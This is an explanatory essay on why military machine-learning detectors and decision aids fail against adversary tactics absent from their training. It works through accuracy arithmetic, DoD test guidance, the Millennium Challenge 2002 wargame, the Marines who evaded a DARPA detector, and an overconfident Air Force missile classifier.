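# How military AI for sensing and command holds up against tactics it was not built for

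## What a learned military system knows, and how an adversary can step outside it

Armed forces use machine learning to find people and vehicles in sensor images, warn of attacks, nominate targets and propose plans. Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which a program learns its behaviour from examples instead of following instructions written by a programmer. Much of this software is decision support, which combines information and recommends a target or an action to a human, who decides. Its performance depends on how closely the situations it encounters resemble its training examples, and in war an opponent can influence those situations. The opponent may wear a disguise, send orders by courier or approach on hands and knees. Such a method is an unmodelled tactic if none of the system's training data, rules or test scenarios represent it.

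AI-enabled systems derive their decision logic from patterns in training data, whereas programmers code the logic of conventional software by hand. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) makes this difference the starting point for American operational testing. An engineer can read a hand-coded rule and see what it assumes about the enemy. A computer-vision model may have hundreds of millions of parameters, according to the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025). These parameters generally have no straightforward interpretation, so an engineer cannot look up the assumptions the model contains.

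### From sensor to decision

Military writers often describe combat decisions with a model by the American fighter pilot John Boyd: observe, orient, decide, act. Feldman, Dant and Massey (2019), in *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems*, apply the model to AI and point out that an adversary who attacks the observe or orient step can cause wrong decisions and actions. An invented example shows where such attacks are possible. A thermal camera on a mast covers the ground in front of an outpost at night, and one person approaches.

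Engineers fixed the camera's wavelength, resolution and viewing direction, and nothing about it is learned. In making these choices, they assumed that an intruder is warmer than the ground and comes from the front.

The images go to an object detector, a program that marks objects of given classes in an image and attaches a confidence to each mark. This part is learned from data. Developers collected thermal images, people labelled the human figures in them, and a training procedure adjusted the program's parameters until its marks agreed with the labels. Relying on the detector therefore means assuming that the enemy will look roughly like the figures in those images. The software then applies a rule, discarding every mark with a confidence below a threshold that someone has to set.

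Fusion software compares the remaining marks with other sources, perhaps a ground radar and a log of radio transmissions. It may use a fixed rule to match two traces to one object (for example, less than 50 metres and ten seconds apart) or another learned model. Either way, the designers expect an enemy to leave traces in more than one source, and a man without a radio leaves none in the radio log. Next, a recommendation step ranks what is left. It may combine a learned score, trained on past incidents, with fixed lists of protected sites and priorities. The ranking relies on future hostile behaviour resembling what is on record.

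The last part of the system is a person with orders, training and little time. In current practice, as American targeting doctrine describes it, a human initiates actions. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that an April 2026 revision of the doctrine also envisions systems in which AI initiates actions and humans monitor them. A Pentagon official maintained, however, that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

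A human operator can catch a detector's false alerts more easily than its misses. When the detector marks a bush as a man, the operator can look at the picture and reject the alert. But when it misses a man, its output is the same as for empty ground, so the operator has no reason to look unless another sensor raises the alarm. Even the protection against false alerts is weaker than it seems, because regular use builds trust until people hand responsibility over to the system, as Feldman and colleagues argue. They count such trust among the factors that contributed to Patriot missile batteries in Iraq firing on their own side.

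### Average accuracy and the attacker's choice

The examples behind a learned system come from a training distribution, meaning a range of situations together with their frequencies. The frequencies matter because of the quantity that training minimises. Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020), in *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, give the standard formulation. A developer would like the lowest expected error over the whole distribution, cannot observe the whole of it, and so minimises the average over the N examples at hand:

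(1/N) · Σ L(xᵢ, yᵢ; θ)

Here x is an input, y its correct label, θ the model's parameters and L the penalty for a wrong answer. A situation that accounts for one example in a thousand contributes about a thousandth of the terms in that sum.

An input unlike the training examples is out of distribution. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) uses the term for inputs ranging from familiar objects against a changed background to wholly novel objects.

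Testers describe a detector's results by its detection rate, which is the share of real targets it reports, and its false alarms, which are reports of a target where there is none. Mistaking a decoy for a real target counts as a false alarm. Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, can mislead badly when targets are rare. The Department of Defense guidebook gives the example of a model that always predicts that terrorists are not about to attack. The model is 99.99999 percent accurate but useless, because its detection rate is zero.

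Lowering a detector's threshold to catch more unusual figures also produces more false alarms, so a unit cannot simply turn up the sensitivity whenever it fears something new. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a camera records a million images, of which 100 contain a person, and that the detector at its current threshold finds 94 of the 100 and raises a false alarm on one empty image in a thousand. The operator already receives about 1,000 false alerts along with the 94 true ones.

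The confidence attached to each mark can be high even for an odd object, which ought to get a low figure. How far the figure can be trusted depends on calibration, the agreement between a system's stated confidence and how often it is right. If a detector is well calibrated, 80% of the marks that carry a confidence of 80% are correct. But calibration too is an average over some distribution, so it can hold for the test set as a whole while failing for one posture in it. In the classifiers that Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues describe, a function called softmax also converts raw scores into numbers that add up to one across the available classes. If such a classifier has only the classes truck, car and tank and is shown a tractor, those three still share the full 100%, and one of them can get most of it.

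The central difficulty fits into one formula. Divide the situations that a system may meet into conditions c, such as postures, kinds of weather or types of ground. Let p(c) be the share of the test set that falls under condition c, and a(c) the system's accuracy in that condition. Then the average accuracy is

A = Σ p(c) · a(c)

with the sum running over all conditions. If the test set has the right proportions, A is a fair forecast of performance against nature, which produces fog and sunshine without regard to the detector. An adversary chooses the condition. Once he does, p(c) drops out of the calculation, and the system's accuracy against the best choice open to him is

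A* = min a(c)

the lowest accuracy in any condition that he can bring about.

In a hypothetical test, a detector is given 10,000 images, each showing one person. In 9,900 of them the person is walking, and the detector finds 9,405 (95%). In the other 100 the person is crawling, and it finds 5 (5%). The overall detection rate is 94.1%, but an attacker who crawls would be detected only 5% of the time.

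A developer who works for a good average can leave the gap open. With the same numbers, improving the detection of walkers from 95% to 96% adds 0.99 percentage points to the average, while raising the detection of crawlers from 5% to 95% adds only 0.90. If the test set contains no crawling, p(c) is zero and a(c) cannot be inferred from the score, however high it is.

The minimum is easy to overstate. It covers only what the adversary can actually do, and crawling across 300 metres of open ground is slow, tiring and hard to do while carrying a heavy weapon. An attacker also has to find the weak condition, whether by luck, by experience or through trials in which he may lose people. A detector that forces every intruder to crawl is useful even if it then misses most of them, but it does not have a 94.1% chance of catching the next one.

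### Weather, computed attacks and chosen tactics

Some misses come from natural changes, such as snow on the ground, a dirty lens, or a unit's move from desert to forest. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025), a study of robustness standards under the European Union's AI Act, describes natural robustness as resistance to disturbances that arise spontaneously where the system works. No one aims these changes at the detector, and their frequency can be estimated, for example from weather records, so average performance remains a sensible summary.

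An adversarial example is an input that someone has computed or searched for, using a model's responses, to make that model err. In the basic version the attacker looks for the smallest change r to an input x that alters the output of the model f:

minimise the size of r, subject to f(x + r) ≠ f(x)

The resulting change can be too slight for a person to notice. A model's resistance to random noise is poor evidence that it can resist such changes. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues report that it takes noise of very large variance to fool most neural networks in practical use, yet for virtually any input, a tiny change in some particular direction is enough. The attacker needs the model, a closely related model, or the model's answers to many queries. This may be less of an obstacle than it sounds, because developers often take a large public model and retrain a small part of it for a new task.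 Anyone can download the public model and look for weaknesses, which Feldman and colleagues warn would likely survive the retraining.

A soldier who crawls past the camera has done none of this. He may never have heard of the detector, and he crawls because soldiers have long approached sentries that way. The change he makes to the image is large and obvious to any human. Defences against adversarial examples may not help here, since they usually deal with small changes to a known input, and a body lying flat instead of standing is a much larger change.

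Researchers commonly divide robustness into natural and adversarial, and an unmodelled tactic does not fit well into either category. A person chooses it deliberately, as with an adversarial example, but it affects the model like a change of circumstances. *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* (2026) notes that an attacker may intentionally induce a shift in the distribution. The categories also overlap in practice, because a crew can paint a vehicle by eye or compute the pattern against a particular detector. Researchers in the American SAIL-ON programme have sorted novelty into finer, formal classes. The rough division is still useful because the remedies differ. Developers can prepare a model for snow by collecting more images of it, and for adversarial examples by adversarial training, which means retraining the model on attacks that have beaten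 it. Before they can prepare it for an unmodelled tactic, somebody has to think of the tactic or suffer it.

### Why more looks may not help

A camera gets many chances to see an intruder, which suggests that a mediocre detector might do well in the end. If each look succeeds with probability d, and the looks are independent, the chance of at least one success in n looks is

1 − (1 − d)ⁿ

With an invented detection rate of 50% per look, five looks give 1 − 0.5⁵, or 96.9%.

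The detector could also average 50% if half of all intruders wore a cloak that hid their body heat completely and it found the other half on every look. A tester who pooled single looks would still measure 50%. But the cloak would cause a miss on every look, so the system would find half of the intruders after five looks and still half after five hundred. The formula for independent looks applies to misses with separate causes, such as flickering noise or a passing branch, whereas a disguise is a cause shared across looks.

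Between these extremes, extra looks help somewhat. If the crawler's 5% chance of being detected were independent from one look to the next, five looks would find him 22.6% of the time. False alarms also accumulate. If a single mark is enough to raise the alert, a false-alarm rate of 1% per look becomes 4.9% over five independent looks. Because repeated looks at the same intruder are not fully independent, a tester needs to count intruders rather than images. Ten thousand frames of one volunteer walking across a field are closer to one observation than to ten thousand.

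Adding a second kind of sensor helps more than looking again with the first only to the extent that the two fail for different reasons. A cloak that hides body heat may do nothing against radar, but a fold in the ground hides a crawling person from both radar and cameras. Likewise, if a hundred sensor masts run copies of one model, a disguise that works against one is likely to work against the rest. Feldman and colleagues call such a monoculture a predictable single point of failure and recommend using several different models for the same task. They add that commercial developers compete on raw performance and so have little reason to supply this variety.

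### Published principles for testing

The people who write test guidance for the American military know most of this. In *Principles for Evaluation of AI/ML Model Performance and Robustness*, Brown, Curtis and Goodwin (2021) present recommendations from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a federally funded research centre, and say that the defence community has in many cases not followed ordinary good practice in machine learning. They first recommend a test set that the developers have never used and that covers the important variations in targets, sensors and surroundings in proportion to their likelihood. They also recommend measuring performance on separate subsets, which amounts to publishing each a(c) along with A.

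Brown and colleagues also want testers to move the data away from the training examples step by step and plot how fast the error grows. For small changes to an input, they ask for the average and worst results. For larger shifts, they ask for new datasets, built with help from intelligence reports, that might represent a threat absent from training. They would allow a more lenient accuracy requirement on data far from the training set. This is reasonable for a rare kind of weather, but less so for an adversary who can choose to create those conditions and will do so because accuracy is low there.

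The Department of Defense guidebook states that systems with machine learning will typically need separate measurements of average and worst-case performance, perhaps by different methods. Conventional test plans measure performance at selected points and interpolate between them, which works if performance changes smoothly. To find failures between those points in learned models, the guidebook recommends sequential red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers and use each result to choose the next trial. It also lists an adversary's responses to friendly tactics among the causes of drift, the decline of a model's performance as the world changes.

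Automated tools can do some of this searching, but they assume an accredited simulation, and the guidebook concedes that a simulation may leave out scenarios that nobody anticipated. This limits what a worst-case figure can mean. If T is the set of conditions in the test and F the larger set that an adversary can bring about, then

min a(c) over F ≤ min a(c) over T ≤ A

A thorough search of the simulator finds the middle quantity. The enemy is interested in the one on the left.

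Operational testing, which examines a system under realistic conditions of use, has a related gap. The Department of Defense manual requires an independent test set that developers never receive and that includes out-of-distribution samples. According to the manual, this set will use pre-existing scenarios, such as defence planning scenarios. The samples may therefore be new to the model, but planners have already written down the tactics in them. The manual does call for tests of evasion, which it defines broadly enough to include a man on his stomach, and the independent set is expected to grow over time. The manual leaves out reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and generative AI until test procedures for them mature.

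The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), the directive on autonomy in weapon systems, ranks above the manuals. It requires testing to give sufficient confidence that such weapons work "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". Scharre (2023), a specialist in military autonomy at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, observed that the wording had changed from "ensure" to "provide sufficient confidence", which he called a softer requirement. It is arguably also more honest, because no test can cover all of F. The provision concerns autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons and does not mention software that only warns or recommends. For any of these systems, a good detector score is at most part of the evidence. CNAS (2025) cautioned that technical measures of a module may not correlate directly with operational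 performance.

### Rules and staffs have the same problem

The reasoning about p(c) and a(c) does not depend on machine learning. A hand-written rule that raises an alarm for any warm object taller than a metre would miss every crawler, and so would fail more consistently than the learned detector. The Aegis system, which controls air defence on American warships, uses hand-written rules in its automated modes. Feldman and colleagues describe how, before each deployment, a board of officers and senior enlisted sailors reviews the mission and prepares packages of behaviour that the captain can activate. These packages reflect what the board expected the ship to meet.

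Learning also adds difficulties. According to the Department of Defense guidebook, learned models can be more sensitive to small changes in input than traditional software and can have more extreme worst cases. Engineers usually know a physical system's limits and the points where its behaviour changes abruptly, such as the speed of sound for an aircraft. For most learned models, no theory predicts where the equivalent points are, and they may be scattered through the normal range of use instead of at its edges. By contrast, a sergeant could spot the flaw in the metre-high rule by reading one line. But new examples can sometimes repair a gap in a learned model for which no one could write a good rule.

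To judge how much of a failure is due to the learned component, it helps to imagine a human doing its job. If an alert sentry watching the same camera picture would have seen the crawling man, the detector is at fault, and training it on images of crawling people might fix the problem. If the camera was pointed the wrong way, the sentry would have missed him too, and retraining the detector would not help. In a third case, the detector raised the alarm but an officer dismissed it because he was sure the enemy would come by the road. Staffs prepare for the enemy they expect, and their expectations can be wrong whether or not they use software.

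## Millennium Challenge 2002, the wargame in which a low-technology force sank a fleet

In the summer of 2002, the American armed forces held a wargame to test whether a headquarters that understood its enemy thoroughly could win a war quickly. The officer playing the enemy sent his most sensitive orders by courier, attacked first and sank much of the American fleet in a computer simulation. The organisers soon restored the ships. Critics of high-technology warfare have cited the result ever since, often with more confidence than the records justify.

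Congress ordered Millennium Challenge 2002, and U.S. Joint Forces Command ran it from 24 July to 15 August. The command, which no longer exists, developed and tested ways for the services to fight together. *Millennium Challenge* (Zenko, 2015), which draws on interviews with most of the senior officials and on the command's own 752-page report, puts the cost at $250 million and the number of participants at 13,500. Live troops used nine training sites and other participants worked at 17 simulation locations, although the command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report* gives a total of 25, not 26. Engineers linked 42 simulation programs so that real and imaginary units could share one battlefield.

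The scenario was set in 2007. A rogue commander controlled much of a weak state on the Persian Gulf, had chemical and biological weapons, and sheltered terrorist groups. Lieutenant General B. B. Bell led the American side, Blue, with 350 people. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, played the rogue commander and led Red, with 90. A third group, control, ran the game and ruled on the results of combat.

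Many wargames follow a script that requires certain attacks and responses from both sides, Slate explains. A smaller number allow free play, in which the red team (the people acting as the adversary) chooses its own moves and can win. General William Kernan, who headed the command and had personally picked Van Riper, promised free play on the eve of the game and said, "The OPFOR [opposing force, or red team] has the ability to win here."

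### A model of the enemy, built by hand

*Millennium Challenge 2002* (Myers, 2002), an article by an analyst at the command, sets out the hypothesis that the force of 2007 could win rapidly and decisively against a determined enemy if a better-organised headquarters had an "operational net assessment" and used "effects-based operations". In effects-based operations, planners choose actions for their effect on enemy leaders' will and ability to resist, and destruction is only one of several means. They therefore need a theory of what effects each action will have.

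Operational net assessment was supposed to supply that theory. Analysts would treat the adversary as a system of systems, with military, political, economic and informational parts, and find the points where pressure would have the most effect. *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002) is the transcript of a Pentagon briefing held a month after the game. In it, Major General Dean Cash, whose directorate had developed the concepts, describes the product as a kind of matrix. The matrix combined information from seven intelligence systems and arranged it as causes and effects, so that a planner could look up what would follow from a given action.

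The game used no machine learning, so it does not measure how a learned model performs. Kernan told the same briefing that his command had built the assessment "through human means" and that this had severely limited it.

The wargame still bears on automated command because Joint Forces Command wanted machines to take over analysis and planning. Kernan asked for a databank and tools for predictive analysis, and Myers recommended that the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, develop the technology. Cash recalled that two years earlier he had imagined a "smart box" that would take in a problem and produce courses of action, which are plans stating which forces do what, when and by which route. Language-model planning tools, which the Air Force has recently tried in experiments, come close to that description. The Spoils of War commentary *the us military rigged a war game* similarly compares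 operational net assessment with the Pentagon's current AI-assisted programme for joint command.

By September 2002 Cash had changed his mind about the box and thought the work depended much more on education, discussion and judgement. A reporter asked whether the command had run into an "artificial intelligence wall", where a commander sees something that a codified staff cannot. Cash agreed, and added that someone would have to prove it.

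### Red's opening strike

The most detailed account of the game from Red's side is a secret memorandum, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), which Van Riper signed on 12 August, three days before the game ended. The Pentagon released part of it in 2024, eleven years after the first request, according to the National Security Archive (2024). Van Riper explains that he kept electronic communications to a minimum because everyone knew how well Blue could intercept them. Couriers carried the most sensitive messages, and flashing lights from control towers replaced the radio calls that aircraft normally exchange while taxiing for take-off. Red used mobile and satellite phones only for routine matters, and in code.

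Van Riper also reduced the need for messages. He gave his subordinates orders that stated a purpose and left the method to them, and he relied on officers who had known each other long enough to understand what was wanted. He wanted to be "in command" of his forces while they operated "out of any direct control".

Blue had meanwhile given Red reasons to strike first. It issued an ultimatum with eight demands and a deadline of 27 July, which Van Riper took to be when Blue planned to attack. The American government had recently announced a policy of pre-emption, Blue had rebuffed two attempts to open talks, and a second group of amphibious ships entered the Gulf early on the 27th. The day before, Red had rehearsed the air part of its attack over land with about two-thirds of the aircraft, and Blue had not reacted.

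Red then attacked with missiles from ground launchers, commercial ships and low-flying aircraft that kept radio silence. According to Zenko, Red also sent swarms of speedboats packed with explosives. The fleet's Aegis air-defence system could not cope with so many missiles at once.

Accounts of the damage differ. Zenko reports 19 ships sunk, including the carrier, several cruisers and five amphibious ships, and quotes Van Riper's recollection that it took "five, maybe ten minutes". The online encyclopaedia article *Millennium Challenge 2002* reports that cruise missiles sank 16 warships. Task & Purpose's *The lost lesson of Millennium Challenge 2002* also reports 20,000 casualties, and gives the duration as ten minutes in one place and twenty in another.

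Van Riper's memorandum gives two assessments from the time. A retired naval officer with 30 years in surface warfare examined the simulated hits and concluded that Blue had lost several major warships, four amphibious ships and other vessels. Control ruled that Red had destroyed four ships in all, none of them a major warship or an amphibious ship. According to Van Riper, control had worked backwards from the smallest fleet with which Blue could continue the exercise. If so, control's figure is useless as an estimate of damage, but the officer's figure is also only an expert's judgement about simulated missiles. The memorandum also records that Blue shot down twelve Red ballistic missiles within 13 minutes on 27 July, which is consistent with a very short attack but does not prove that there was one.

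### Blue had the warning in its files

Van Riper reports that Blue's model of the enemy included Red's methods. The operational net assessment database described his command system, including its reliance on means other than radio. An intelligence summary of 15 July noted that Red was training over water, apparently so that missiles from ships and aircraft would reach an important American vessel almost simultaneously.

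Blue nevertheless planned as though Red would behave like a modern Western force. Intelligence staff in the control group used a separate simulation to work out how Blue's attacks would affect Red's communications. They assumed that when Blue knocked out certain nodes, Red would switch to mobile and satellite phones, which Blue could intercept. They changed their minds only after detailed briefings on Van Riper's methods. The simulation therefore did not account for the couriers, although the database did.

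Cash told reporters that the tool was supposed "to see all, know all" and that "obviously, it failed". He had access to both sides' plans during the game and could see that Blue's staff had no idea a strike was coming. Their commander had some idea, which Cash attributed to almost continuous talks over a shared network in which senior officers compared impressions. Blue was also using new tools with its old planning procedures, which Cash thought had hampered the staff.

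Blue had the relevant information stored, but the people who had to act on it were not told what it meant. This matters for automated command because better sensors or a larger database would not have helped much. Blue needed a person or a machine to connect a training flight over water with an ultimatum about to expire, and to warn the commander that together they meant an attack.

### Faults in the simulation

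The loss of the ships is weaker evidence than it seems because of two faults Kernan described. Real amphibious ships taking part off California had to stay in narrow sea lanes because of commercial shipping, and when they came close to shore, the software moved the simulated fleet to match. This suddenly put ships that would normally have stayed beyond the horizon within sight of the coast, and Red attacked at about that time.

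The other fault concerned the ships' defences. The naval simulation assumed that ships were in the open sea and could not properly handle airliners and merchant ships. When operators switched on the automatic self-defence systems, they fired at civilian traffic, so the operators switched them off. Asked whether cruise missiles had caused most of the losses, Kernan conceded that they might have, because the defences were missing.

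Van Riper's memorandum addresses another defect, which kept some of Blue's missiles from shooting down missiles launched by aircraft. The naval expert removed every hit by such a missile from his calculation, which restored only one ship, the cruiser *Antietam*. This correction was generous, but it did not account for the fleet's position or the defences that operators had switched off, so one cannot infer from the game how a real Aegis fleet would have fared against the same salvo. The staff's surprise is more reliable evidence, since neither the sea lanes nor the disabled defences explain why they did not expect an attack.

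A reporter at the briefing said the Navy's complaint about the ships' position was not entirely convincing, because the Navy claimed to be preparing for combat in crowded coastal waters. Cash answered that he saw a problem with the concepts more than a naval problem, and he asked why the staff had not anticipated any of it.

Critics later objected that the simulation let Red do the impossible, with couriers who delivered orders instantly and small boats that carried missiles too heavy for them. People who repeat this objection usually cite no document or witness. Kernan and Cash had good reason to raise it in September 2002, when Van Riper's complaints were in the press, but they mentioned neither the couriers nor the boats when they listed the simulation's defects.

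The boats also mattered less than the popular story suggests. Van Riper groups them with the fishing fleet, pirates, mini-submarines and captured freighters, and writes that these "had minimal effects". He had no obvious motive to play down one of his own weapons. Even if the software overrated the boats, the result would probably have been much the same without them.

The claim about couriers is more plausible. Van Riper says he visited his air, land and sea commanders in their rooms at the test site, so delivering an order may have taken only a walk down a corridor. The released text of his memorandum gives no rule for how long couriers took to travel. But Blue had sent Red a separate diplomatic warning on 23 July, before the ultimatum, and Red had rehearsed on the 26th. A force that has agreed on its plan days ahead needs few last-minute orders, and a motorcycle courier travelling at a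 realistic speed would probably have been fast enough. The objection is unproven, and the documented faults in the simulation are a much better reason for caution.

### From a restart to a script

After the strike, Kernan had the exercise controllers refloat the fleet. Paratroopers, Marines and transport aircraft were waiting for a live landing, and the aircraft were available for only 36 hours. *How MC 02 played out from USJFCOM's perspective* (2006), a blog essay on the dispute, quotes General Peter Pace, vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, defending the decision. He argued that if Blue was destroyed on the first day and sat idle for 13 more, the services would lose 13 days of experiment.

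This is a good argument for a restart. The exercise had already provided the lesson of the fleet's sinking, and a second round could show whether Blue had learned it. Zenko reports that Bell's side applied the lesson and beat off later attacks. But that success means little unless Red was still free to try something else.

From the beginning, control barred Red from starting major attacks at night because Blue lacked the staff to operate round the clock. On 29 July it changed the rule for ground forces to let Blue, but not Red, initiate combat at night. On the same day, according to Van Riper, the exercise director began sending instructions directly to Red's chief of staff. Messages from control reproduced in the memorandum show Red's air-defence units switching on their radars so that Blue could find and strike them. If enough of the units survived to threaten the landing, control would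 turn them off.

Control also forbade Red to fire at the aircraft bringing in Blue's troops. When Blue could not assemble enough strength to take four islands, control had the defenders of two of them surrender. Van Riper resigned as Red's commander six days into the game and stayed on as an adviser.

Chemical weapons caused the sharpest dispute. Van Riper intended to use the nerve agent sarin if Blue invaded the mainland, and the exercise director refused to allow it. Kernan explained that real commanders would have waited or landed elsewhere, but his troops could do neither within 36 hours. Cash maintained that such an attack did not suit the character his staff had created for the rogue commander. Van Riper replied in his memorandum that the character, as originally written, was clearly ready to use chemical weapons. Kernan's reason is easier to accept than Cash's, because limits based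 on character let the organisers decide in advance what the enemy would never do.

On 16 August the *Army Times* reported Van Riper's charge that the command had rigged the game, in an article reproduced in Fabius Maximus' *Recommended reading* (2008). Kernan denied in September that he had preconceived anything. He said that an exercise trains troops in established methods, while an experiment needs particular conditions to examine new ones, and he thought Van Riper had judged an experiment as if it were an exercise. However, the command acknowledged in its final report that it had restricted Red's free play "to the point where the end state was scripted", and that the script ensured a Blue victory.

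Some of the command's findings still hold despite this admission because they did not depend on Red. A new communications system let the joint commander stay in touch with more than 400 planners and commanders while in flight. A standing team of 55 specialists prepared a replacement headquarters in under two weeks, after the original had left for Afghanistan. Van Riper accepted that the event had perhaps helped to develop procedures as a training exercise. He denied that it had shown the concepts to work against an enemy who thinks and adapts, and it could not have shown this once the end was scripted.

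Anderson and Dilegge (2015) go further in *Six Rules for Wargaming*, writing that smaller tests had already gone so badly that independent analysts recommended dropping all three of the main concepts, and that the command then replaced those analysts with its own. Both men had taken part on the critical side, Anderson on Van Riper's team and Dilegge on another red team that supported the event.

### Missiles that nobody had found

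The command had held a smaller game, Unified Vision, in May 2001, with Van Riper leading a landlocked regional power. His forces had 21 ballistic missiles buried deep underground. Zenko reports that at a crucial point the game's controllers told him Blue had destroyed all of them. Blue's commander had never known where they were, but the controllers assumed that future American sensors would be able to find them. The command afterwards told Congress that the game had corroborated effects-based operations. When Van Riper protested, it promised him an honest game with free play the next year.

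The probability of destroying a hidden missile has two factors:

P(destroyed) = P(found) · P(destroyed if found)

Control's ruling set the first factor to 1, so Blue would have received the same result with excellent sensors, poor sensors or none at all. Setting it to 1 was also a strong assumption. If Blue had a 95% chance of finding each missile and the searches were independent, its chance of finding all 21 would be 0.95²¹, or about 34%. To have even odds of finding them all, Blue would need a chance of nearly 97% for each.

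Such an assumption is legitimate if the game serves another purpose. A command can give its staff perfect information to see what they would do with it. It may learn something about their decisions, but not whether that information will be available in war. Similarly, if a model nominates targets and the game's controllers insert the correct ones whenever it misses them, Blue's victory is not evidence that the model works.

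The same mistake occurred in several parts of Millennium Challenge. By Van Riper's count, Blue fired 67 more ballistic-missile interceptors than would have existed in 2007, even if the first 50 of a new type had arrived a year early. He warned against drawing any conclusion from the apparent success of these defences. He also disputed Bell's claim that a Blue plan for a small raid on a terrorist group was a success for operational net assessment. Van Riper writes that the information came straight from a special-operations cell within control, and that staff later altered the record to connect it with the database.

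The hunt for the rogue commander partly tested Blue's reconnaissance. From 1 August, Red entered his location in the simulation, and Blue searched with its own sensors but did not find him. From 5 August, the exercise controllers scripted his location each day, and Blue's special forces killed him on 9 August, as scheduled.

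## Two American detector tests: Marines in a cardboard box and a misjudged missile classifier

Millennium Challenge had no machine-learning component, and its organisers took away the red team's freedom within days. About fifteen years later, a small DARPA trial let eight Marines approach a detector trained to recognise people in any way they liked. An Air Force test that became public in 2021 involved no adversary, but it measured how far a classifier's reported confidence exceeded its accuracy, which the Marines' trial had not done.

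### Eight Marines and a robot

DARPA's Squad X programme developed robots, drones and sensors for infantry squads, partly to warn them of people approaching through a town. Paul Scharre describes the programme's trial in his book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), drawing on an account from Phil Root, who managed the programme. Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* quotes Root as saying that people are hard to detect because they look different when walking, standing or carrying a weapon, whereas a tank looks like a tank even when it moves.

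A squad of Marines spent six days walking around in front of the detector to provide training data. On the seventh day they played a game. According to Business Insider's *Marines fooled a DARPA robot by hiding in a cardboard box* (2023), the robot stood in the middle of a traffic circle, and any Marine who touched it undetected would win. Two Marines somersaulted for 300 metres. Two others hid under a cardboard box, and Root recalled that "you could hear them giggling the whole time". Another stripped a fir tree and walked along behind the branches. The robot detected none of the eight Marines. Press accounts of the book describe how only five of them approached.

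Nobody has published the model, so we can only infer what it had learned. It probably relied on features the walking Marines shared, such as a tall, narrow outline, a head above shoulders and two legs swinging in turn. A somersaulting man is roughly round, and his head and feet keep changing places. A box covers the outline completely. The tree is the least clear case, because a man carrying one still walks upright, but the branches break up the edges of his head, arms and shoulders.

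The book gives the same explanation, that the system had been trained to detect walking humans and could not handle anything else. Business Insider attributes this passage to Scharre, while PetaPixel's *U.S. Marines Outsmart AI Security Cameras by Hiding in a Cardboard Box* attributes it to Root. The difference matters a little because Root, unlike Scharre, had worked with the system.

The passage adds that a human would easily have seen through the tricks. This is surely true of the somersaults and probably of the tree, although no account mentions anyone showing the same images to a person. But a sentry might also ignore a cardboard box in a single picture of a street. On the spot, he would notice it because he knows that boxes do not move by themselves, and because he would hear the giggling. A program that examines each frame separately cannot detect the movement, however well it recognises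 people, and a camera does not record the sound.

### How much eight misses prove

Eight misses in eight attempts sound decisive, but the number is small. The highest detection rate that still leaves a 5% chance of n misses in a row is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For eight separate attempts, this limit is 31%. Since four of the Marines worked in pairs, there were at most six separate attempts, which raises the limit to 39%. On the count alone, the detector could normally catch a third of such intruders and have missed these by chance.

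The length of the approach is better evidence. Somersaulting for 300 metres takes minutes, and a camera would normally produce hundreds of images in that time. If the detector had an independent 5% chance of spotting the two men in each image, it would have had a 99.4% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰) of finding them within 100 images. The misses therefore almost certainly had a shared cause. The men's posture is the obvious candidate, but a badly set threshold or a short detection range could also explain them. Ruling these out would require knowing how often the robot detected Marines who walked up to it normally that day, and the published accounts do not mention such a comparison.

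The Marines were probably the ones who had spent the week in front of the robot. If so, they also had an advantage over a real enemy, because they knew exactly what the robot had seen. But none of their tricks required that knowledge.

DARPA has confirmed only the outline of the trial. A spokesperson told Business Insider that it appeared to be "an early prototype test" in a part of the programme called Squad X Core Technologies. The spokesperson said that in the next experiment the team "demonstrated a detection ability that exceeded expectations in a far more challenging environment". No technical report on either experiment is public, and the claim of improvement is even less detailed than the account of the failure, which includes a number.

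None of the accounts gives a date for the trial. Root joined DARPA in May 2017, according to *Philip Root* on The Org, a career-profile website, and became deputy director of another office in June 2019, according to DARPA's *Philip Root*. If he ran the trial as programme manager, it took place between those dates. The first full Squad X experiment, which DARPA's *Squad X Improves Situational Awareness, Coordination for Dismounted Units* (2018) reported in November 2018, already used sensing tools from Core Technologies, so the trial may well have come before it.

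Later versions of the system relied on more than a person's outline. Stone's *Knock, knock. Who's there?* recounts how Root, after tests in early 2019, described a robot that reported the motion it had detected, a still image and any weapon in view. It also used infrared. Motion detection might have caught the moving box, and the still image would have let a Marine decide whether to worry about it. DARPA's *With Squad X, Dismounted Units Partner with AI to Dominate Battlespace* (2019) also lists ground radar and electronic surveillance, some of it simulated. But engineers had also trained the system to prioritize doors and windows, which is a new assumption about where the enemy will appear. Neither of DARPA's two announcements gives a detection rate.

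### The missile classifier

Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior intelligence officer on the Air Force staff, described the other test at a public event. Defense One reported his remarks in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, which Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Radar Sweep* listed on 13 December 2021. The Air Force first gave an experimental target-recognition program data from a sensor that searched for one surface-to-surface missile from a slanted angle. It then gave the program data from a different sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead. Simpson put the program's accuracy on the new data at "maybe about 25 percent" and its confidence at 90%.

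The sensor, the viewing angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, though Defense One calls the change a subtle tweak. The angle may have caused most of the drop in accuracy, since a long object looks very different from above than from the side, but the published figures are not enough to confirm this. Air Force Times later wrote that the program had scored 25% "in real conditions", which is more than Simpson's description supports. No enemy had hidden or altered anything, so the test is not direct evidence of how the program would handle tactics it was not built for.

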